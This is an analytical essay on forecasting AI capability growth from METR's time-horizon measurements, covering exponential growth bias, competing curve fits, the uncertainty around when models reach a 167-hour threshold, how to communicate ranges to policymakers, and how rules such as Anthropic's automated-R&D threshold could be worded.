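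We can't tell from the medians how much each explanation contributed. The panelists' written reasons could help, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round in which people who agreed about the direction of AI's effects disagreed deeply about the causes. An expected slowdown and a strict reading of the question are more plausible explanations for the experts' date than an error in compounding. The public's date, 2037, is so late that many people probably weren't extrapolating from 1.5 hours at all.

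### The comparison with early COVID-19

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued in his September 2025 blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that people were repeating a mistake from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. He recalled that politicians and journalists treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend in cases had made its scale predictable. Similarly, he wrote, people notice that AI models still make mistakes and conclude that the models will never do a job well. Citing METR's measurements, he predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

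That prediction came true early on METR's 50% measure, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but the best model in May was still at about three hours on the 80% measure. Neither measure shows how long a model can work alone.

The mistake Schrittwieser describes is different from a failure to compound. A person who judges AI's future by its present errors assumes almost no growth, rather than extending the trend in a straight line. Giving a doubling time might help someone who has never seen the trend, but it won't help someone who has seen it and doesn't believe it will continue.

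The most serious reply concerns that second person. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped logistic curve:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^−(δ1·t + δ2))

Here h is the 50% time horizon of a model released at time t, γ is the level at which growth stops, and δ1 and δ2 set the speed and timing. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where h is half of γ. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

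This comparison favours the sigmoid more than it should. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so a 10% miss counts the same at any length. Scoring both fits in units of time favours whichever comes closest to the few longest time horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

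Later models also exceeded the fitted curve. The leading models around June 2025 had time horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours. If that was half the maximum, growth should have stopped at about three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by December 2025, before the preprint appeared, and public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. METR had warned that fitting a logistic curve before growth slows can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

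The more lasting part of the argument explains why growth looked exponential. Ge and colleagues model a time horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic model's abilities and one for those added by training it to reason step by step. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can grow exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally flatten. In their fit, the sigmoid for the basic model passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. If they are right about the mechanism, the trend lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new sources of improvement.

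An epidemic has a clearer reason than AI progress to grow by a constant percentage, because each infected person infects others. It also slows for clear reasons, as people change their behaviour or become immune. The comparison with COVID-19 supports paying attention to a trend early, but it doesn't show that the AI trend will last.

However, knowing that growth must end doesn't help much in predicting when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens but denies that this is a reason to expect it soon. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either curve, though the title of their conference version is less cautious: *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

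The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness" and cites a preprint from the University of Pennsylvania, where Ge and colleagues work, as an amusing example. But researchers who fit a sigmoid on a computer aren't relying on faulty intuition about compounding. If their forecast is too low, they have chosen the wrong curve, and lessons in compound growth won't correct that mistake.

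### No test of a correction

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a remedy for exponential growth bias helps people read an AI trend. Meikle's study with self-chosen growth rates came close, because it showed people the result of compounding. But it showed everyone a projection and had no comparison group that made forecasts without one.

The panel's repeated surveys can't replace such a test. Experts surveyed in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. New AI models released in those nine months could have caused the increase, even if no one got better at extrapolating.

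## Turning a measured AI trend into dates, with its uncertainty

AI forecasters have made errors mainly by starting from an old measurement or choosing the wrong growth rate, and either mistake can move a predicted date by months or years. METR's newest trend comes from November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. We can use this trend to estimate when a model will reach 167 hours, which is about a month of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

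### One trend, several wordings

Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 9.5 months, so a trend at 27 hours on 20 November 2026 would reach 167 hours in early September 2027. The table words the same trend in four ways and shows the mistake that linear thinking would cause with each.

| Wording | Correct method | Linear mistake |
|---|---|---|
| About 21% a month | Multiply 27 by 1.21 repeatedly until it passes 167 | Adding 5.7 hours every month gives 24 months |
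| Tenfold a year | Find when the rise reaches 6.2-fold | Spreading the year's gain evenly gives 7 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | Count 54, 108, 216 and interpolate | Adding 27 hours every 3.6 months gives 19 months |
| 167 hours in about 9.5 months | None needed | None |

The yearly wording is unusual because linear thinking gives a date that is too early. At tenfold growth per year, the time horizon would rise from 27 hours to about 272 in a year. A straight line between those points lies above the exponential curve, so it reaches 167 hours too soon.

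A straight line through past data gives a much later date. The longest time horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and has since grown by an average of 1.3 hours a month. At that pace, the remaining 140 hours would take about nine years, until November 2035. A straight line can therefore give an answer of seven months, two years or nine years, depending on which two points it connects.

The last row of the table builds on the wording that worked best for the Swiss students by giving the reader the result of the calculation, but it hides the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate.

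### How far each uncertainty moves the date

If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait to reach the threshold is also twice as long. The starting value matters less, because halving it adds only one doubling time to the wait, however far away the threshold is. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 months | Early September 2027 |
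| Starting value really 62 hours | 5.1 months | Late April 2027 |
| Starting value really 11.7 hours | 13.8 months | Mid-January 2028 |
| Doubling every 4.2 months | 11.1 months | Late October 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18.4 months | Start of June 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 8.7 months | Mid-August 2027 |
| Each doubling 10% slower than the last | 10.3 months | Late September 2027 |
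| 80% success instead of 50% | 18.3 months | Late May 2028 |

The two alternative starting values apply a factor of 2.3. According to ErnestScribbler, a systematic error in human completion times could shift METR's earlier results by that much. The same analysis found a smaller problem that makes time horizons too short. METR times a task by averaging only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%. That would bring the date forward by one to two months.

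Random error can matter more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the ends of that interval are seven months of progress apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 13 months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks at the time, and the human completion times for those tasks were more often guesses. Adding longer tasks helps with the shortage but may make the time estimates worse, because paying several engineers to spend a month on the same task is expensive.

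An error in the starting value shifts the forecast date more if it also distorts the growth rate. If every time horizon since 2025 is too high by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But suppose only the latest figure is too high, at 27 hours instead of 11.7. Someone who calculates the doubling time from the first and last points would then get 4.2 months instead of 5.6, and would expect the time horizon to reach 167 hours in 11 months instead of nearly 22. A trend fitted to many models is less sensitive to one bad measurement.

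The doubling time has also kept changing. ryan_greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. The doubling time may still be getting shorter, or a few unusually strong models may have made it look shorter than it is.

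If the doubling time continues to change, the date for a nearby threshold moves little, but the date for a distant one can move by several months. If each doubling takes 10% more or less time than the last, the date for a time horizon of 167 hours moves by less than a month. Reaching 2,000 hours, a full working year, takes 22 months if the doubling time stays constant, 17 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 29 months if each takes 10% more.

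### Choosing the success rate

METR estimates a model's chance of success from a task's length, using a curve on which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, each time the task length doubles. This makes the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons easy to calculate:

log2(h50/h80) = ln(4)/β

h50 and h80 are the time horizons at 50% and 80% success. By tdo's figures, GPT-5's h50 was about 2.5 doublings longer than its h80. If the gap is the same for the best current models, it will take almost nine months for h80 to reach today's h50. With a seven-month doubling time, it would take about 17 months.

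Some evidence supports using the same gap. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a version with one β for all AI models predicted results better than METR's original version on 11 of 12 measures. They tested it on the older tasks, so results may differ on the new ones.

Neither percentage is the natural choice. As Metavert points out, an 80% success rate is more useful for deciding what to delegate without checking. Many jobs need something closer to 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

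People also fail at long tasks, so another option is to compare models with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the human participants. The time horizon doubled every 1.9 months on this measure and every 6.8 months on the 50% measure over the same period. So the choice of standard can change the growth rate as well as the starting value.

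The growth is faster partly because the comparison depends on where two falling curves cross, one for the model and one for people. If the human curve falls almost as steeply as the model's, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. If human log-odds fell 72% as fast as the model's, that alone would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9. Small measurement errors also move the crossing point a long way, so this trend is much less certain than the 50% trend.

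### What an hour means

Hours of time horizon are a less uniform unit than dollars in a savings account or cases in an epidemic. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks attempted by 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

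They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But the tasks used to measure the trend can make it speed up or slow down even if AI progress is steady. Nobody knows whether they would speed up or slow down growth from 27 to 167 hours, because METR considered its older tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

The estimates also depend on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models' progress in 2025 was on tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where METR had only 14 tasks. Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR revised them in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. That revision alone would make the projected date for 167 hours about three months earlier. An analyst who combines November's figure of 27 hours with results from the older tasks may mistake the effect of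 changing the tasks for progress.

In a note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers on the original study complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. A 50% success rate can also combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

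### Reaching 167 hours without replacing a month of work

The 167-hour threshold refers to a single coherent task, which is easy to confuse with a month of someone's job. METR counts only tasks that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Much of an employee's month consists of short tasks, and a model might handle those well before it reaches 167 hours. But employees also know their projects, talk to colleagues and do work that no program can score. METR's figures describe a newcomer with little context, and the models it tested did worse on messier tasks. Depending on the job, AI's real effect could come before the threshold or long after it.

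The dates also depend on the field of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas outside software, such as self-driving and general computer use, though the data for many of them were less robust. METR found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with a time horizon 100 times shorter would reach any given threshold two years later at the same growth rate.

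The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, which is harder when success is vague or slow to appear. A fast trend on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

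Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is already very large. Naam compares a benchmark-based estimate with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how their models perform in the companies' own work. At 80% success, the estimated time horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' time horizons would then be about 12 and 9 minutes.

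The comparison exaggerates the gap because the 26.7 hours was converted from scores on a different index of AI capability, not measured by METR. It is more than five times the 4.9 hours that METR's November result would imply at GPT-5's ratio. OpenAI's figure is about 1/24 of 4.9 hours, which is still a gap of more than four doublings. Naam also reports that OpenAI's time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. If the growth rates differ, adding a fixed delay to the benchmark date won't give the date for real work.

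This matters because people use the chart to support much broader claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share it often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The trend alone can't support that claim, even if METR has measured it perfectly.

### Why people expect trends to level off

When people extend a rising trend by eye, they often make it flatter than it was. Psychologists call this trend damping. It can look like exponential growth bias, but it may reflect a belief that growth will slow rather than a failure to account for compounding.

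Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested three explanations for why people damp trends, meaning they forecast them as less steep than they are. People might start from the last data point and adjust too little, they might be influenced by other trends in the same experiment, or they might have learned that real trends tend to level off. The first explanation failed because people made shallow or already slowing trends too steep. Other trends in an experiment did influence forecasts, but in a large online study people damped a trend even when they had seen no others, which fits the third explanation.

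Damping is often sensible. In *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, Gardner and McKenzie (1985) added damping to a statistical forecasting method and tested the result on 1,001 time series. Straight-line trends often overshot when extended far ahead, and the damped forecasts did particularly well over long periods.

With compound growth, however, mild damping can have large effects. METR's trend currently adds 0.28 doublings a month. If that amount shrank by 5% every month, the time horizon would reach 167 hours after about 13 months instead of 9.5. If it shrank by 10% every month, the time horizon would level off at 153 hours and never reach 167. Someone who expects "a gradual slowdown" could mean either, and they probably can't tell 5% from 10% by intuition.

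To separate damping from poor arithmetic, a survey would have to ask forecasters what growth rate they expect in each future period and compare their final estimate with the value those rates imply.

### Four curves with nearly the same past

An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential. The table compares METR's trend with three logistic curves that have different ceilings. All four pass through 27 hours in November 2026 and share an underlying doubling time of 3.6 months.

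| Months from November 2026 | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 150 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| −7.2 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| −3.6 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 3.6 | 54 | 53 | 48 | 46 |
| 7.2 | 108 | 100 | 77 | 70 |
| 10.8 | 216 | 182 | 111 | 96 |
| Time to 167 hours | 9.5 months | 10.3 months | 18.1 months | Never |

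At every past date in the table, the curves are within 20% of one another. METR's confidence intervals are far wider than that, so its data can't distinguish the curves. The curves still differ by less than 20% after another 3.6 months, although growth in the lowest curve has clearly slowed by then.

A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling. This is a problem for Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, and also for anyone who treats a good exponential fit as evidence that no ceiling is near. METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no slowdown so far, but a reader watching the 150-hour curve in the table could have said almost the same in November.

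### Arguments about a coming slowdown

The best reasons to expect a slowdown come from the causes of progress. For example, AI companies can't keep increasing the share of their computing power that goes to reinforcement learning forever. If growth slowed in May 2027 to its earlier pace of about threefold a year, the time horizon would reach 167 hours at the end of December instead of early September. Even such a sharp slowdown would delay this threshold by less than four months, because most of the growth needed to reach it would already have happened.

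In reply, an Astral Codex Ten essay lists forecasts that expected a trend to level off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar power's growth would stall. But one trend in the essay did stop. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engines until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. New methods can likewise extend AI's growth for as long as researchers find them. The forecasts in the essay were also chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are right.

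For people who don't understand what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, by which a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In the version the essay uses, the chance that a trend of age a ends within a further time x is:

P = x / (a + x)

If we count AI's current growth from 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years and a 10% chance that it ends within the 9.5 months needed to reach 167 hours. But if the relevant trend is the fast growth since March 2025, it is only 20 months old, and the chance that it ends within those 9.5 months rises to 32%. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these ages, so it is less neutral than it seems.

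Other researchers expect progress to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

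That range changes the dates considerably. If time horizons had previously doubled every six months, they would reach 167 hours in about 12 months with progress 1.3 times as fast, 8 months with progress twice as fast, or 5 months with progress three times as fast. The conversion is rough because METR's assessment covered one company and relied partly on a broader index of capability.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward sharply in response to METR's assessment. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's human researchers before 2029. After the assessment, all of them expected this in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

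The evidence behind such a large change is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

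Events can also make one side look right too early. The Foundation for American Innovation says that OpenAI and Anthropic released strong new models the day the sigmoid preprint appeared, effectively debunking it. But the releases couldn't rule out a sigmoid with a higher ceiling.

### Does giving a range reduce trust?

The answer to the 167-hour question should be a range of dates, but officials may worry that giving a range will make people trust the number less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments covered topics such as immigration and global warming. Some people saw only a figure, while others were also told that it was uncertain, in words or with a numerical range.

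People in these experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was described in words. This is good evidence that giving a range need not reduce trust much. But the figures were mainly about the present or past, and a forecast of AI progress is more uncertain and more disputed.

A range can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide when to pay for salting icy roads. Those who received numerical uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions overall than those who received only the forecast, and they trusted the forecast more. People made the best decisions when they received both uncertainty estimates and advice, while advice alone didn't help.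 Participants could learn how reliable the forecasts were over many similar decisions, but people who plan around a single AI threshold can't.

People sometimes misunderstand ranges. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people differ widely in which values within a range they consider most likely. More numerate people were more likely to assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate to the range made this assumption more common.

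The midpoint of a range can mislead when a trend is exponential. If a starting value of 27 hours could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, the range is 11.7 to 62 hours. Its midpoint is 37 hours, and using that instead of 27 would make the date for reaching 167 hours more than a month and a half earlier. The same uncertainty is symmetrical when expressed as dates for reaching 167 hours, which run from late April 2027 to mid-January 2028, with early September 2027 in the middle.

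## What policymakers and researchers could use, and how to test it

Officials, analysts and researchers would plan around dates like these, but most experiments on exponential growth bias tested students or online volunteers. Expertise seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

### Experts and officials

*How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments on long-run growth. Both laypeople and experts clearly underestimated growth at rates above 1%, though the experts did so less. The experts were advanced students of economics and business administration, according to *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022), so they don't represent senior officials well.

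One question was how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year (Mother Jones, 2009). The correct answer is 238.64%. About 90% of participants guessed too low, and only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the correct one (quoted in Econlib, 2009). Most participants therefore guessed below 119%, less than the 125% they would have got by ignoring compounding completely.

Prizes for accuracy made participants spend longer on the questions but didn't improve their answers. A workable method, such as counting doublings, might have helped more. The Mother Jones columnist guessed that an economy growing at 5% doubles in about 12 years and so quadruples in 25, which means growth of 300%. Doubling actually takes about 14 years, so the columnist's answer was a quarter too high, but most participants missed by more than half.

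Experts had a much bigger advantage in forecasting COVID-19. Teichman and Zamir cite an April 2020 survey that asked how many cases the United Kingdom would have by the end of the year. The median expert said 4 million and the median layperson said 250,000. The eventual figure was about 6.4 million, which is 1.6 times the experts' estimate and 26 times the laypeople's. Experts also knew more about epidemics, so a better understanding of compounding may explain only part of the gap.

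There is very little evidence on officials. Teichman and Zamir mention one study, by Wagenaar and Sagaria, whose participants included members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee.

### Late laws and expert advice

Teichman and Zamir argue that governments tend to respond late to exponential threats because either officials or voters underestimate the growth. They cite a simulation of New York City, which had 203,261 COVID-19 cases by 31 May 2020. In the simulation, starting social distancing one week earlier would have cut that to 41,366, about a fifth as many, and starting one week later would have raised it to 1,407,600, about seven times as many.

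The simulation estimates the harm from delay but doesn't show why officials delayed. Officials also had to weigh the damage from closing businesses and schools. Teichman and Zamir accept that nobody can make strong causal claims about the bias in lawmaking. They also warn against treating everything that grows quickly as a threat, because exponential growth is hard to recognise early and nobody knows when it will slow. They recommend close monitoring, which allows better predictions as data accumulate.

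Teichman and Zamir's main remedy is to give experts a larger role. They would follow the example of Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008. The committee advises the government on five-year carbon budgets and the long-term target, while elected officials make the final decisions. Teichman and Zamir credit it with building agreement on climate policy, and other countries have copied the arrangement. But no one has tested whether the committee made officials better judges of growth. Small differences in assumptions can make experts' models disagree widely, and the models can reflect their makers' biases.

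A similar committee for AI would need access to data that companies keep confidential. It could publish the measured trend, a range of dates, and its reasons for expecting growth to continue or slow, and leave policy decisions to elected officials.

Teichman and Zamir also want courts to take exponential growth into account. A judge who underestimates it may strike down an early measure as disproportionate because the problem still looks small. But courts that follow this advice could also uphold a burdensome restriction on a trend that soon levels off. Legislators could limit that risk by giving early measures an expiry date and renewing them only if new measurements show that the growth has continued.

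### Matching the help to the task

No single remedy suits everyone who reads an AI trend. The table separates what experiments support from what is still inference.

| Reader | Suggested help | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker with a few minutes | Range of dates for reaching a threshold, and why the threshold matters | Swiss students judged growth better with doubling times and a time question; ranges cost little trust in other fields | Officials will use an AI range well, and a stated reason will limit overreaction |
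| Researcher who can calculate growth | Checks on the starting value, growth rate and curve | AI forecasters have made errors in all three | The checks will reduce those errors |
| Standing team | Calculator with adjustable assumptions, and practice with scored forecasts | Spreadsheets and calculators raised the number of correct answers; feedback improved some forecasts | The skill will carry over to AI trends |

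A busy policymaker needs a finished calculation. Suppose a government agency tests AI models on tasks that take a skilled person up to a month, or 167 working hours, and needs four months to replace the tests. Once models can do most of those tasks, the tests will no longer show how much better newer models are. A useful briefing would state these facts and then say when METR's current trend reaches 167 hours, which is early September 2027, with a range from late April 2027 to mid-January 2028.

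With a four-month lead time, the agency should start work in early May 2027 to be ready for the central estimate, or in late December 2026 to be ready for the earliest date. Without the reason and the lead time, the agency might be alarmed by the same range or ignore it.

Researchers can do this arithmetic themselves, so help for them should focus on the inputs. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from AI companies' revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. The combined rate could rise without either OpenAI or Anthropic growing faster, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total.

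Combined growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. For example, if one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The longest AI time horizon can also come from different companies at different dates, so an analyst should fit each company's models separately before concluding that progress has accelerated. The analyst can also leave out the newest model, try a different starting year and fit a curve that levels off. If any of these checks moves the projected date by a year, the briefing should say so.

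A standing team can build these checks into its tools. In their literature review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) distinguish remedies that people apply to their own thinking from remedies that organisations build into their decisions. They suggest interactive tools that draw possible AI futures from a probability distribution. The experiment behind this suggestion tested how people judge probabilities, so it is a guess that such tools would also help people judge growth. Teichman and Zamir cite slightly more relevant evidence that computer-based decision support may reduce growth bias somewhat. They also cite a study in which people judged growth more accurately when they saw the differences between successive values, which a calculator could easily display.

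Practice works best when feedback comes quickly. In another experiment that Teichman and Zamir describe, people made 100 predictions of the next value in a series, saw the correct answer after each one, and became very accurate. When they had to predict two values before seeing the answers, their errors were still small but about ten times as large. Forecasts of AI progress take months to resolve, so a team would get little practice from them alone. It could practise on old series with the names and dates removed, then keep scores for its real forecasts.

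### Expected or observed progress

Organisations can also decide in advance what they will do when a trend reaches a threshold, which should make overreaction less likely. But the rule has to specify whether they will act when they expect the trend to reach the threshold or only after they observe that it has.

One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, concerns AI research that AI itself speeds up. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, for the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

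In November 2026, several documents reached different conclusions about this threshold within a week. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputed Anthropic's account of the summer. METR published its wider assessment the same day. That assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

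| Document | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Speed-up of less than 2 | Leading indicators |
| METR's review of that report, 5 November | Private figures imply 1.97; July's models had plausibly crossed the threshold | Observed |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Speed-up of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Observed |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain | One model |
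| Anthropic's share-sale filing, 10 November | Threshold met | Expected from future models and the overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. A rule worded only as "when AI doubles the pace of progress" would have left people arguing about which statement counted.

The summer's dispute shows that observations can be too imprecise to settle whether a rule's threshold has been crossed. A speed-up of 1.97 is practically the same as 2, and METR's later range is far too wide to separate them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible in its private version, although its central estimate was slightly below 2. A rule should therefore state how sure the organisation must be, such as a 50% or 90% chance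 that the true factor exceeds 2. It should also fix the period for comparison, because METR's baseline began in March 2024, while Anthropic's policy uses progress without much help from AI as its baseline.

Waiting for observation also takes time. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and an evaluator compares the latest 12 months with the old pace. After m months, the average speed-up over those 12 months is:

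S = 1 + m/12

The measured speed-up is only 1.5 after six months and reaches 2 after a year. A shorter comparison period would show the change sooner but would also be more affected by one unusually strong model.

Rules based on expectations can trigger action earlier, but outsiders may be unable to check those expectations. Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how large a speed-up it expects or when, and METR could not publish some of its evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts. Expectations can also be wrong. Based on the METR researcher's February forecast, a rule triggered by an expected time horizon of 60 hours could have taken effect nine months before public models reached even 27 hours.

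Evidence that looks like observation can also depend on a chain of assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that, judging by observed progress, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra then estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra's model squares that figure, so this would take four to nine times as much research labour. A further adjustment brings the estimate to about ten times, which Cotra notes fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain.

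That agreement is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A rule should therefore specify which measurements count and make staff impressions a reason to investigate.

A practical compromise is for an organisation to respond to a published forecast with steps that it can easily reverse, such as closer monitoring and extra tests, and to reserve burdensome restrictions for when measurements show that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's plans for its threshold mostly involve recording AI development, looking for security threats and testing models, with reports that outsiders review. But if a safeguard takes longer to build than the time left before the crossing, waiting for measurements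 would make it late. The organisation then has to start building it based on the forecast, which makes a fixed date for reviewing the forecast more important.

The organisation should also record which version of the rule applies. Anthropic lists three versions of its policy that took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026.

### A trial with three kinds of growth

A randomised trial could compare several of these remedies. All participants would see the same past values of a quantity, but each group would see a different summary of them.

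| Group | Summary for a quantity that has just doubled in four months |
|---|---|
| Growth rate (control) | It grew by 100% in the last four months |
| Doubling time | At its latest rate, it doubles every four months |
| Time to threshold | It will reach twice its present level in four to eight months, depending on whether growth keeps its percentage or its latest gain |
| Practice | Same summary as the control group, after 20 practice forecasts with feedback |

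The groups without practice should spend the same time on an unrelated lesson. The time-to-threshold group gets more information than the others, so a better result in that group would support the message as a whole but wouldn't show that the wording alone made the difference.

Most importantly, the test should include some series that grow linearly or level off, so that participants can't do well just by guessing high. The table gives values four months apart, and participants predict the value eight months after the last one.

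| Series | Past values | Correct answer | Repeating the latest percentage | Repeating the latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 320 | 320 | 160 |
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60 | 71 | 60 |
| Levelling off | 10, 50, 70, 80 | 87.5 | 104.5 | 100 |

In the last series, each gain is half the one before. The instructions should tell participants that every series keeps following its pattern. Otherwise, a low answer could be a reasonable forecast of a slowdown. Neither shortcut works for all three series, so participants have to notice how each one is growing. The doubling-time message might even make people less accurate on the last two, because it describes growth as though the percentage growth rate were constant.

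The main measure should be each person's absolute error, for the reasons that Ambuehl and colleagues' experiments made clear. The bias score doesn't suit series that aren't exponential, so the trial could count errors in doublings:

E = |log2(estimate / correct answer)|

An estimate that is half or twice the correct answer has an error of 1. Someone who multiplies the last value of every series by four gets the exponential series exactly right but has an average error of 1.10 across all three series. Someone who always assumes the latest gain will repeat has an average error of 0.40. Guessing high on every series in this way therefore scores worse than assuming linear growth, although it would score perfectly on a test that used only exponential growth.

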